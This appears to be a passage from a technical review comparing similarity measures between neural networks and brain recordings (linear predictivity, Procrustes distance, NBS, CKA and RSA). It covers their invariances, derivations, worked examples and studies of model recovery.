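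Some of the asymmetry may come from sample size. A few hundred recorded neurons can predict at most a few hundred dimensions of a layer with thousands of units, so a layer that spreads its variance over more dimensions must score lower in reverse. The comparison between monkeys doesn't rule this out, because it compares two samples of neurons, whereas a researcher can read out a network layer in full. Muzellec and Kar list the dimensionality of a network's features among the influences on reverse predictivity.

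In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained image networks with a penalty that made the variance of one layer fall off more steeply from one principal component to the next. They used no neural data in training. They then compared the layer with 168 recording sites in IT cortex over 3,200 images, using ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation in each direction. In the networks with the steepest fall-off, reverse explained variance rose from 12% to 29%, and the effective number of dimensions fell. The harmonic mean of explained variance in the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%.

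The paper describes the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but its figures suggest a larger one. If the numbers describe the same networks, a harmonic mean of 31% and a reverse score of 29% imply a forward score near 33%, while the baseline's harmonic mean of 20% and reverse score of 12% imply a forward score above 40%. The networks became easier to predict from the neurons partly because they contained less that the neurons didn't capture. It is less clear whether they also became more like the brain.

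### Whether the best score picks out the right model

If linear predictivity measures shared structure, it should identify the right model when that model is among the candidates. Because the brain's mechanism is unknown, researchers can test this by using a known network in place of the brain.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether linear regression scores could identify a known network's architecture, using six image networks that included convolutional networks, a transformer and the recurrent CORnet-S. For nearly every target, the matching candidate had the same architecture but was trained from different random weights. The test used ridge regression with nested cross-validation, up to 3,000 units per target layer and no noise, which should make identification easier than with real recordings. The correct architecture had the highest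 median score for most layers, but not for several layers of three of the networks. When the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, CORnet-S scored higher than the correct architecture for some layers, so a neuroscientist relying only on these scores would have wrongly inferred recurrence.

The stimuli also mattered. Images of texture and noise, which earlier benchmarks used for early visual areas, separated the candidates less well than more realistic images did, even for early layers. Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could answer a broader question that neuroscientists care about, whether the target uses convolution or attention. They left the target's exact architecture out of the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. The two groups' scores overlapped for almost all layers. They conclude that regression gives "reasonable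 identification capability" under ideal conditions, but that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicts the brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. If a network predicts a brain as well as it predicts another network with the same architecture, a better model of the brain has little room to score higher.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise and far more data, but their target was human behaviour. In their dataset, people see three pictures of objects and pick the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a linear map W to 4.5 million of these choices, so that the inner products in $YW(YW)^\top$ served as the similarities between pictures. The picture outside the most similar pair is the likely odd one out. They then set the randomness of each fitted model's choices to match the disagreement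 between people.

The researchers used each fitted model as a simulated participant. They generated choices from it, fitted maps from scratch for all 20 networks to those choices, and checked which network best predicted choices about new images. They repeated this with 30 random samples of stimuli for each of the 20 models, giving 600 simulations per dataset size. *Model recovery* is the share of simulations in which the model that generated the choices also predicted them best. Guessing would give 5%.

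With a few thousand triplets, recovery stayed below 20%. At about 100,000, which Avitan and Golan call typical of small experiments, it was below 50%, and at 4.2 million it was still below 80%. Adding ten more candidates lowered the plateau to about 70%. Even the broad type of network that had generated the data (supervised, unsupervised or image-text) was identified correctly only 73.7% of the time.

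When Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 leading principal components, they were no better at recovering the network that had generated the data. This suggests that wide networks are not selected simply because their maps have more weights. The errors were also systematic, with one network repeatedly identified as the source of data that others had generated.

Their explanation is that the linear map changes the distances between pictures. A network whose original distances are far from human ones needs a map that changes them a lot to fit human choices. The data it then generates reflect the refitted distances more than its own, and other networks can reach those distances with their own maps. A regression across pairs of models supported this. The generating model's lead over competitors was smaller when its map had changed its distances more, and when the fitted representation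 used more dimensions. Restricting the map improved recovery but markedly lowered accuracy on human choices. With the least restricted map, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the human data, and none was significantly ahead of the others.

These percentages depend on which 20 networks are compared, and Avitan and Golan caution that choices between three pictures can't show how severe the problem is with neural data. A recording gives a graded response from each neuron for each picture, which is far more informative than a single choice, but a real comparison never includes the true model among the candidates. Recovery above 70% with 20 candidates shows that the score carries real information about the source, but the score is weak evidence for preferring the winner over a close second.

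### Why researchers use it anyway

The main argument for linear predictivity is that it reflects what the next stage of processing can use. A downstream unit or neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so anything a linear map can extract is directly available to it. By this standard the target, the rotated model and the reweighted model are equivalent, and the model that lost B is defective. The argument is weaker if each unit carries noise, because a faint signal is then harder to read than a strong one. In that case, adding a ridge penalty makes the score more realistic.

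A second argument is that brains differ. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, note that the estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex varies by up to a factor of two between people, and that even the number of identifiable brain areas can vary. Neurons therefore cannot be paired one-to-one across a population of people. Under a score that required such a pairing, even a second healthy human brain would fail, so the comparison has to allow some flexibility. They propose to measure how much by fitting maps between animals. Avitan and Golan similarly argue that even a network that processes images much as people do is unlikely to arrive at the same representation unaided. For some purposes, such as an interface that decodes brain activity, accurate prediction is the goal whatever the mechanism.

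Linear predictivity can even be too strict. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images, then used cross-validated ridge regression to predict each copy's units from another's. The copies were close to linearly related at every layer before each unit applied its nonlinear function to its summed input. After that step, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately accurate, because a nonlinear function of a weighted sum is generally not a weighted sum of the nonlinear functions. Firing rates correspond to activity after the nonlinearity, so a moderate linear score between a network and a brain may partly reflect this effect, even where the underlying computation is the same.

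## RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance, which ignore rotation

Linear predictivity gives the reweighted model a perfect score even though its distances between pictures differ from the target's. Procrustes distance, CKA and most forms of RSA depend on those distances, so they give the reweighted model a worse score but still give the rotated one a perfect score.

### Procrustes distance and its angular form

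Procrustes distance comes from shape analysis, a branch of statistics that compares such things as anatomical forms and handwriting. Its formula is

$$P(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ \rVert$$

No trial and error is needed to find the best rotation. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert X - YQ\rVert^2 = \lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top Y Q)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, and four steps maximise it:

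1. Compute $X^\top Y$, which holds the sum over stimuli of each target unit's activity times each model unit's activity.
2. Factor it as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_i$, the singular values.
3. Rewrite the trace as $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma V^\top Q U)$. The matrix $V^\top Q U$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1 and the trace is at most $\sum_i \sigma_i$.
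4. Choose $Q = VU^\top$. This turns $V^\top Q U$ into the identity matrix and reaches the maximum.

The squared distance is therefore $\lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\sum_i\sigma_i$. For the reweighted model, with units $u$ and $3v$, $X^\top Y$ is diagonal with entries 12 and 12, so the squared distance is 40 + 40 − 48 = 32 and the distance is 5.66. For the rotated model, the singular values sum to 40, so the distance is zero.

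Procrustes distance grows when the model's activity is uniformly too large or too small. The angular form removes this dependence by dividing by the size of both representations:

$$\theta(X,Y) = \arccos \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS}(X,Y) = \cos\theta(X,Y)$$

The reweighted model has an NBS of 24/40 = 0.60, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. If we first scale both representations to $\lVert X\rVert = \lVert Y\rVert = 1$, the Procrustes distance $P$ carries the same information as NBS, since $P^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{NBS}$.

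NBS stands for normalised Bures similarity, after a distance used in quantum information theory. Its usual definition involves no rotation. It starts from the tables of inner products between stimuli, $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\bigl[(K_X^{1/2} K_Y K_X^{1/2})^{1/2}\bigr]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)}}$$

The two definitions agree because the squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$ are the non-zero eigenvalues of $K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}$. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most similarity measures into two groups. Measures in the first group, such as regression and Procrustes distances, fit an explicit map between units. The second group includes RSA, CKA and NBS. They showed that the angular Procrustes distance is equivalent to NBS, so it belongs to both groups.

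The table version also works for representations of different widths. In the rotation version, researchers either pad the narrower representation with silent units, which gives the same result as the table version, or project both representations to a common width. Khaous and Wisniewski point out that the definition of Procrustes distance doesn't specify that width.

### Linear CKA and its perfect scores

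Linear CKA compares the same two tables by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert\,\lVert K_Y\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables. In its second form, CKA uses the same singular values as NBS but squares them. The reweighted model scores (144 + 144)/(36² + 4²) = 288/1,312, or 0.22.

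The count of dimensions that CKA leaves free relied on the fact that linear CKA equals 1 exactly when the model is a rotated, uniformly scaled copy of the target. For one direction of the proof, if $Y = cXQ$ with Q orthogonal and c > 0, then $YY^\top = c^2 XX^\top$, so the tables are proportional and their cosine is 1.

Conversely, suppose the cosine is 1. Two vectors have a cosine of 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other, so $YY^\top = c^2XX^\top$ for some $c > 0$. Let $Z = cX$, so that $YY^\top = ZZ^\top$, and add columns of zeros if necessary so that Y and Z have the same number of columns. For any vector of weights $a$, the weighted sum of the rows of Z has squared length $a^\top ZZ^\top a = a^\top YY^\top a$, which is also the squared length of the same weighted sum of the rows of Y. In particular, a weighted sum that is zero for Z is zero for Y, so sending each row of Z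 to the matching row of Y defines a linear map between the spans of the rows. This map preserves lengths, so it is a rotation from one span to the other. The two spans have equal dimension, and so do their orthogonal complements, so we can extend the map to a rotation Q of the whole space. Then $Y = ZQ = cXQ$.

Kernel versions of CKA replace the inner product with another measure of similarity between two patterns and centre the resulting tables. The most common is the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/\ell)$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It depends only on distances, so the score still ignores rotation. But if $\ell$ is fixed, the score doesn't ignore overall scale. With $\ell = 40$, the four-picture target scores 0.99, not 1, against a copy of itself with all activity doubled. A perfect score also no longer guarantees a scaled copy, because it requires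 only that the quantities $1 - \exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/\ell)$ be proportional in the two systems, and a model with enough units can satisfy this without having proportional distances. Klabunde and colleagues report that the RBF and linear versions gave similar results in the experiments by Kornblith and coauthors.

### RSA as a family of scores

RSA is a family of scores, because the researcher chooses both the distance used to fill each system's table and the method of comparing the two tables, usually a correlation between their entries above the diagonal. Both choices affect which transformations the score ignores. If the distance is Euclidean, squared or not, rotation changes no entry in the table, so the score ignores rotation however the tables are compared.

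Pearson correlation, the usual choice when the score has to be differentiable, also ignores multiplying every distance by the same positive number or adding the same number to every distance. Multiplying corresponds to scaling the model's activity, but adding can hide a real difference. Suppose a model has the target's units $3u$ and $v$ plus three more, $2u$, $2v$ and $2w$. The extra units add 32 to every squared Euclidean distance, so the target's values of 4, 36 and 40 become 36, 68 and 72. Pearson RSA on these squared distances is exactly 1, but linear CKA is 0.93.

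This slack disappears when there are enough stimuli. Adding a constant to every squared distance takes activity in all m dimensions, where m is again the number of stimuli minus one. If model and target both have fewer than m units, the constant must be zero. Pearson RSA on squared Euclidean distances then gives a perfect score to the same models as CKA, namely rotated and uniformly scaled copies of the target. The slack can return when training uses small batches of stimuli.

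Spearman correlation ignores more differences because it uses only the order of the distances. A model with units $1.1u$ and $v$ has squared distances of 4, 4.84 and 8.84, in the same order as the target's. The model's Spearman RSA is therefore 1, although A has nine times the variance of B in the target and only 1.21 times in the model. Its CKA is 0.84.

Some researchers use the Mahalanobis distance in RSA, which divides out the noise that neurons share from trial to trial. If the noise is estimated from the same units, any invertible linear remixing of them changes the noise in a compensating way, so the distance stays the same. This version of RSA can therefore ignore any such remixing, as linear predictivity does for the predicting units. The comparison between tables of distances can also account for noise. Diedrichsen et al. (2020) showed that estimated distances are not statistically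 independent and proposed a cosine between tables that corrects for this.

### Correlation distance changes under rotation

The best-known version of RSA doesn't ignore rotation. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, the original method measures the distance between two activity patterns as one minus their Pearson correlation (the *correlation distance*), then compares the resulting tables of distances with Spearman correlation. Correlation distance is still common. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses it to compare brain areas with network layers, and so does *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*.

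Suppose two units respond to two stimuli with activity patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first unit is more active in one pattern and the second is more active in the other, so the correlation between the patterns is −1 and their correlation distance is 2, the largest possible. A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so the patterns become (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The second unit is now more active in both, so the correlation is +1 and the correlation distance is 0. The Euclidean distance between the patterns is $\sqrt{2}$ before and after the rotation.

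The rotated model contains these same patterns. Apart from a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, its activity is (1, 2) for the animal photograph and (2, 1) for the animal drawing, so the correlation distance between the two pictures is the maximum possible. In the target, the patterns for these pictures are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the correlation distance between them is 0. Over all six pairs of pictures, RSA with correlation distance gives the rotated model a score of −0.50 against the target.

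Rotation can change correlation distance because correlating two patterns involves subtracting from each its mean across units. This removes all activity along the axis where every unit is equally active, and a rotation moves different activity onto that axis. Cosine distance skips the subtraction, so it ignores rotation. The example is extreme because with two units every correlation is +1 or −1. With hundreds of units and variance spread over many dimensions, removing one axis usually matters less, and the first of the two brain studies above found consistent results when it repeated its main analyses with CKA. The effect could still be large in a layer where a few directions carry most of the variance.

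Papers often describe RSA as rotation-invariant without stating that this depends on the distance used. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) lists RSA among the methods that typically ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but doesn't specify the distance. The table of invariances in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) marks RSA as rotation-invariant next to the word "Pearson", which may refer to the comparison of distance tables and not to the distance itself. Khaous and Wisniewski do specify that the underlying distance must be Euclidean. Klabunde and colleagues mark the default RSA as not rotation-invariant, but also as unaffected by adding a constant to each unit. The second claim is true only if every unit gets the same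 constant. Adding 10 to the second unit alone turns (2, 1) and (1, 2) into (2, 11) and (1, 12), and changes their correlation from −1 to +1. Centring the columns subtracts a different constant from each unit, so it can also change a correlation-distance table.

### Centred RSA equals CKA

RSA with squared Euclidean distances and linear CKA both ignore rotation, yet they give the reweighted model −0.32 and 0.22. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, traced this kind of disagreement to a centring step. The squared distance between stimuli i and j follows from the inner products:

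$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

The first term is constant along each row of the table and the second along each column, so subtracting every row's mean and every column's mean removes both. The remaining term, $-2K_{ij}$, is unchanged because the representation matrices are already centred, which makes the row and column means of $K$ zero. The centred distance table is therefore −2 times the inner-product table, for both the model and the target. The cosine between the two centred distance tables then equals the cosine between the two inner-product tables, which is CKA.

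The result in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) requires squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison, and the paper does not address Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation doesn't qualify because it subtracts a single mean from the whole list instead of one from each row and column. On the same distance tables for the reweighted model, the cosine is 0.65 without centring, −0.32 with the single mean (Pearson) and 0.22 with row and column means.

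Uncentred RSA scores can look too high because distances are never negative, so two distance tables tend to have a positive cosine whatever the representations are. Williams gives an example with three stimuli in which CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about 1/3, and reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane brings the uncentred score below 1/3. He does not recommend centring in every case. The equivalence between RSA and CKA is useful because bounds on how many stimuli CKA needs also apply to RSA, and statistical tests developed for RSA can be used with CKA.

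Similarly, CKA with an RBF kernel is centred RSA on a transformed distance table. The transformation preserves differences between small distances, while large distances level off towards a maximum. Williams notes that neuroscientists had separately proposed a transformation of this kind, under the name topological RSA, to emphasise which stimuli are neighbours.

The table gives each score for the two models and lists the transformations that score ignores besides reordering the units. The best Procrustes distance is 0, and the best value of every other score is 1.

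| Score | Also ignores | Rotated model | Reweighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | rotation | 0 | 5.66 |
| NBS | rotation, overall scale | 1 | 0.60 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall scale | 1 | 0.22 |
| CKA, RBF kernel with $\ell = 40$ | rotation | 1 | 0.24 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean, uncentred cosine | rotation, overall scale | 1 | 0.65 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean, Pearson | rotation, overall scale, a constant added to every squared distance | 1 | −0.32 |
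| RSA, Euclidean, Spearman | rotation, any change that keeps distances in order | 1 | 0.50 |
| RSA, correlation distance, Pearson | scale and mean of each stimulus's pattern, but not rotation | −0.50 | −0.50 |

We can infer little about how strict the measures are from the order of the reweighted model's scores, because each measure has its own scale below 1. Of the choices here, only correlation distance fails to distinguish the two models.

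### What a rotated representation still offers a linear decoder

Rotation preserves both the distances between stimuli and what a later stage can read out with a linear decoder that is penalized for large weights. As the weight-decay example showed, a readout from the rotated model can give the same output with the same penalty, while a remixing that isn't a rotation can raise the penalty. This is also why the rotated model scored the same as the target itself in every column of the ridge table for linear predictivity.

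Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive several scores from this idea. For a variable z with one value per stimulus, they choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2} w^\top (a\,C_X + b\,I)\,w, \qquad C_X = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$$

with n the number of stimuli. The first term rewards output that agrees with z. The number a sets a cost on the output's activity and b a cost on the weights, which Harvey and colleagues compare to the energy a neuron uses and the resources that strong synapses need. They do the same for Y, take the inner product of the two outputs, and average it over random variables z whose values are uncorrelated across stimuli and have equal variance.

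When the penalty applies only to the weights (a = 0), the average, normalised to a maximum of 1, is linear CKA. When it applies only to activity (b = 0), the average is the mean squared canonical correlation, which ignores every invertible linear map. The penalty on large weights thus distinguishes CKA, which is rotation-invariant, from this more permissive score. With a = 1 and b > 0, the decoder is ridge regression.

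The four-picture example shows what CKA counts as a difference. With a = 0, the best decoder's output is proportional to $K_X z$. If z is $u$, the output is $36u$ from the target and $4u$ from the reweighted model. If z is $v$, the outputs are $4v$ and $36v$. Both factors can be decoded from both systems, but under the same penalty on decoder weights, one system expresses A nine times as strongly as B, and the other does the reverse. This difference lowers the model's CKA score. Whether it should depends on how much noise the next stage faces and how strongly its weights are penalized. CKA also averages over all labellings of the stimuli equally, though a downstream area may need only a few. Harvey and colleagues suggest using fixed sets of decoding targets instead.

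They also relate Procrustes distance to the average squared difference between the two decoders' outputs, $\Delta^2$. With a = 0, and with X and Y scaled so that the sum of squared activations is 1 in each, their bounds are

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; \Delta^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}$$

Here R, the participation ratio, is the effective number of dimensions along which $K_X$ and $K_Y$ differ. It equals $(\sum_i|\delta_i|)^2/\sum_i\delta_i^2$, where $\delta_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_X - K_Y$. For the reweighted model, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and −0.8, so R is 2, the smallest value it can take. $P^2$ is 0.8, and $\Delta^2$ is 1.28, which equals the upper bound.

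A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that linear decoders will give similar outputs on average. The converse holds only if R is small. At R = 100, the upper bound limits Δ to 0.2 even when P is at its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$, so a small decoding difference is weak evidence that the geometries are similar. Harvey and colleagues call Procrustes distance the stricter measure in this sense. The distinction applies only to imperfect matches, because P and Δ are zero for the same pairs.

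Representations with similar geometry support similar linear decoding, but networks can perform the same task with different geometries. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks of different architectures solved a task with similar dynamics but different geometry, and other work in which geometry depended on incidental factors such as the order in which a network learned tasks. Almudévar and Ortega similarly conclude that representations containing the same information about the input support the same tasks, but that two networks can support one task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details.

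These measures also use straight-line distances through activity space, which can cut across the surface where the activity lies. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate this with a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Distances along the sheet are identical, but the two shapes score as very different under Procrustes distance and CKA. They argue that distances along the surface reveal more about the computation. But the rolled sheet would be harder to read with a linear decoder, so the better choice of distance depends on what the next stage of processing can do.

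### Why it helps to have a true distance

A metric is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only for equivalent objects, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Procrustes distance and its angular form are metrics. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Williams and colleagues developed their family of distances partly because RSA and CKA are not metrics and so give no sound basis for clustering models or averaging over them.

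Using 1 − CKA as a distance can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose three one-unit models have activity $u$, $u$ turned 30 degrees towards $v$, and $u$ turned 60 degrees towards $v$. For single units, CKA is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so 1 − CKA is 0.25 for each neighbouring pair and 0.75 for the outer pair, which is more than 0.25 + 0.25. The angular Procrustes distances are 30, 30 and 60 degrees, which satisfy the inequality. Taking the arccosine of CKA also fixes the problem, because it gives the angle between the two centred kernel matrices, flattened into vectors, and angles obey the triangle inequality.

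When a network is trained to match one animal's neural recordings, the triangle inequality limits its angular distance from another animal's responses to the same stimuli. If the network is 20 degrees from one monkey's recordings, and those are 15 degrees from a second monkey's, the network is at most 35 degrees from the second monkey's. 1 − CKA does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so it gives no such limit unless CKA is first converted to an angle.

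## How much structure a high but imperfect score can miss

Training on a similarity score seldom reaches a perfect value, so it also matters how much a model that scores 0.9 or 0.99 can differ from its target. A score can ignore a difference completely, as CKA ignores rotation, or it can fall so little that a model gets part of the target entirely wrong and still scores close to 1. Linear CKA and NBS have the same invariance class and, for any given target, the same solution set, but NBS falls much further when a model loses a component with low variance.

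The model that lost B is a small example, because no linear decoder can recover B from it. The table compares it with the reweighted model, which keeps both factors.

| Score | Model that lost B | Reweighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.988 | 0.22 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean, Pearson | 0.98 | −0.32 |
| NBS | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| RSA, Euclidean, Spearman | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear predictivity, R² pooled | 0.90 | 1 |
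| Linear predictivity, R² averaged over units | 0.50 | 1 |

Although CKA is stricter than linear predictivity, it gives a higher score to the model with a missing factor. This can happen because strictness, as defined here, concerns only perfect scores. Similarly, Spearman RSA gives perfect scores to more pairs of representations than Pearson RSA does, but its score falls further here because losing B swaps the order of the two largest distances.

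### What it costs to lose a component

Cloos, Li and colleagues derive the cost in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They take a target whose i-th principal component has variance $\nu_i$, keep every component but the k-th, and replace that one's activity over the stimuli with random noise of the same variance. The result is the model Y. The effect on both scores follows in three steps:

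1. In the coordinates of the principal components, $X^\top X$ is diagonal with entries $\nu_i$. If the noise is uncorrelated with all of the target's components, $Y^\top Y$ is the same matrix.
2. $X^\top Y$ is then diagonal too. Its entries are $\nu_i$ for the components that survive and 0 for component k.
3. These entries are the singular values in the formulas for CKA, which squares them, and NBS, which doesn't.

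Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\nu_i^2}{\sum_i \nu_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\nu_i}{\sum_i \nu_i}$$

CKA equals the remaining share of the summed squared variances, and NBS equals the remaining share of the summed variances. The model that lost B fits the assumptions exactly because $w$ is uncorrelated with $u$ and $v$, so its CKA is 1,296/1,312 and its NBS is 36/40. When Cloos and colleagues replaced single components in five sets of monkey recordings, the measured scores closely followed the formulas.

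The gap widens when many small components are lost together. Suppose the target has one component of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 0.1, so the small ones hold half of the total variance of 20. The squared variances are 100 for the large component and 0.01 for each small one, and they sum to 101. A model that keeps the large component and replaces the others with unrelated noise of the same variance scores 100/101 = 0.99 on CKA and 10/20 = 0.5 on NBS. The noise can be uncorrelated with everything else only if there are at least 202 stimuli. If the model's small components are zero instead of noise, each score is the square root of the value above, or 0.995 and 0.71.

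Many researchers report Procrustes similarity as an angle, rescaled so that 90 degrees becomes 0 and 0 degrees becomes 1. The arccosine is steep near a perfect match, so small drops from a perfect score look larger on this scale. An NBS of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees and a rescaled score of 0.91. The same conversion lowers the CKA of the model that lost B from 0.988 to 0.90. The conversion preserves the ranking of models and the direction of the gradient but changes the gradient's length. In training, its main effect is to give the score more weight relative to the task loss as the match improves.

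With few stimuli, the assumption of uncorrelated noise fails, and a high score is even weaker evidence of similarity. For two unrelated random representations with p units each, CKA on n stimuli is about p/(p + n), which is 0.89 for the earlier example of 2,048 units and 256 stimuli. This bias is common in brain data because recordings often have many channels and few stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the bias and describes a debiased version of CKA that removes it.

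### Which components an optimiser recovers first

The two scores have different gradients, which matters for training. We again treat Y as a free table of activations and ignore the denominators, which only normalise. The numerator of CKA is $\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top K_X Y)$, whose gradient is $2K_XY$. Along this gradient, the i-th component's pattern grows at a rate proportional to $\nu_i$ times the amount of that pattern already in Y. The numerator of NBS is the sum of the singular values, and its gradient is the target, rotated to fit Y as closely as possible. This gradient contains the i-th pattern with size $\sqrt{\nu_i}$, however little of it Y contains.

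In the hundred-component case, the large component's relative growth rate under CKA is a hundred times that of a small one, while under NBS the push on it is only ten times as strong. The difference is largest when training starts exactly at the model that lost B. There, the gradient of CKA has no component along $v$. It drives the second unit's activity to zero, and the score settles at 0.994 with B still missing. Under NBS, even a tiny amount of $v$ receives the full push. An ordinary network starts with a little of every pattern, so CKA would normally recover the small components too, but late.

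This agrees with the order that Cloos and colleagues observed. They began with random numbers in a table of the same shape as the recordings and adjusted them to raise one score at a time until it came close to 1. Along the way they measured how well the table could predict each principal component of the recordings. The component with the most variance always came first. Optimising angular Procrustes similarity brought in the low-variance components at much lower scores than optimising CKA did. In a two-dimensional test target, the scores behaved alike when both components had equal variance and diverged as the second became weaker. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variance in each component, they got nearly the same curves. So the order depends mostly on how the variance is distributed, and very little on what the neurons encode. (The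 optimiser was Adam, so the growth rates above hold only roughly.)

Two of the five sets of recordings came from prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field, while monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The other three came from motor cortex during reaches in eight directions, from IT cortex while monkeys viewed objects of eight categories, and from V1 and V2 during the presentation of texture and noise images. At each stage of the optimisation, Cloos and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the task variable from the synthetic data and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the recordings.

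No single score was "good" for every measure and dataset. For the prefrontal recordings, the score at which a classifier could extract 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. Angular Procrustes similarity had to exceed about 0.5 for those recordings but 0.8 for the frontal eye field. For the latter, a classifier never read the cue nearly as accurately from data optimised for CKA or unregularised regression as from the recordings, even when scores were near 1. The variance formulas suggest this happened because the classifier needed several principal components of the recordings to read the cue, while a score dominated by the largest ones can be almost perfect without the rest.

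Some of the optimised data encoded the task better than the recordings they were meant to match, and this remains unexplained. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the recordings' low-variance components didn't reproduce the gain.

The choice of score also affects comparisons between actual networks. The same researchers trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, on the two dot tasks. Different measures ranked different networks as most similar to the brain. The measures even differed on whether the networks beat a baseline made by averaging the neural activity over all conditions, which keeps each neuron's average time course but removes all differences between conditions.

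### Whether one high score guarantees another

To find which pairs of scores can occur together, Cloos and colleagues optimised a synthetic dataset towards chosen values of two measures at once, and repeated this over a grid of values. For the frontal eye field recordings, a high angular Procrustes similarity implied a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could have a wide range of Procrustes similarities. Part of this asymmetry comes from the angular scale, on which a score of 0.9 requires an NBS of 0.988. The scale doesn't explain all of it, because the hundred-component case has a CKA of 0.99 and an NBS of only 0.5.

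Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, seem to prove the opposite. Most of their paper asks when networks that solve the same task must end up alike, but one of its lemmas says that near-perfect linear CKA forces a small Procrustes error. Rescale the model so that the two tables of inner products have the same size, and let c be the CKA and r the rank of the difference between the tables, which is the number of dimensions in which they differ. Then, for a model no wider than the target, the squared Procrustes distance P² satisfies

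$$P^2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2r(1-c)}\;\lVert K_X\rVert$$

For any fixed r, the right-hand side goes to zero as c approaches 1. How close c must come depends on r.

For the model that lost B, the tables differ in two dimensions, $v$ and $w$. The bound on the squared distance is 8, a fifth of the total variance of 40, and the actual squared distance is also 8. A CKA of 0.988 therefore guarantees a fairly small error when only two dimensions differ. In the hundred-component case, the tables differ in 200 dimensions, a hundred for the lost components and a hundred for the noise. The bound is 20, and the actual squared distance equals it. But 20 is also the total variance of the target, so a CKA of 0.99 does not guarantee a smaller error than a model that outputs only zeros would leave. CKA would have to exceed 0.9999 to guarantee an error below a tenth of the variance.

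The two results are therefore compatible. Yamins and Nayebi describe the limit of a perfect score, and Cloos and colleagues describe scores that an optimiser or a trained network might reach. Yamins and Nayebi's bound grows with r, and it tightens when the rank is fixed and no component's variance can become arbitrarily small. High CKA is good evidence of similar geometry when the target has a handful of strong components. If the target has a long tail of weak components, only the last fraction of a percent of the score depends on them.

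The other half of the joint optimisation result, that high Procrustes similarity forces high CKA, also depends on the target. Harvey and colleagues say that their bounds on decoding formalise it. But those bounds limit the raw difference between two decoders' outputs, while CKA also divides by the size of the tables, which is small when the variance is spread thinly. Suppose a target has 10,000 components of variance 0.001, and a model contains an exact copy of it plus one unrelated component of variance 1. The extra component adds only a tenth to the target's total variance of 10. NBS is 0.95 and linear predictivity is perfect, but CKA is 0.10, because the square of the one large variance is 100 times the sum of the 10,000 small squares. High Procrustes similarity guarantees high CKA only for targets whose variance is concentrated in a few components.

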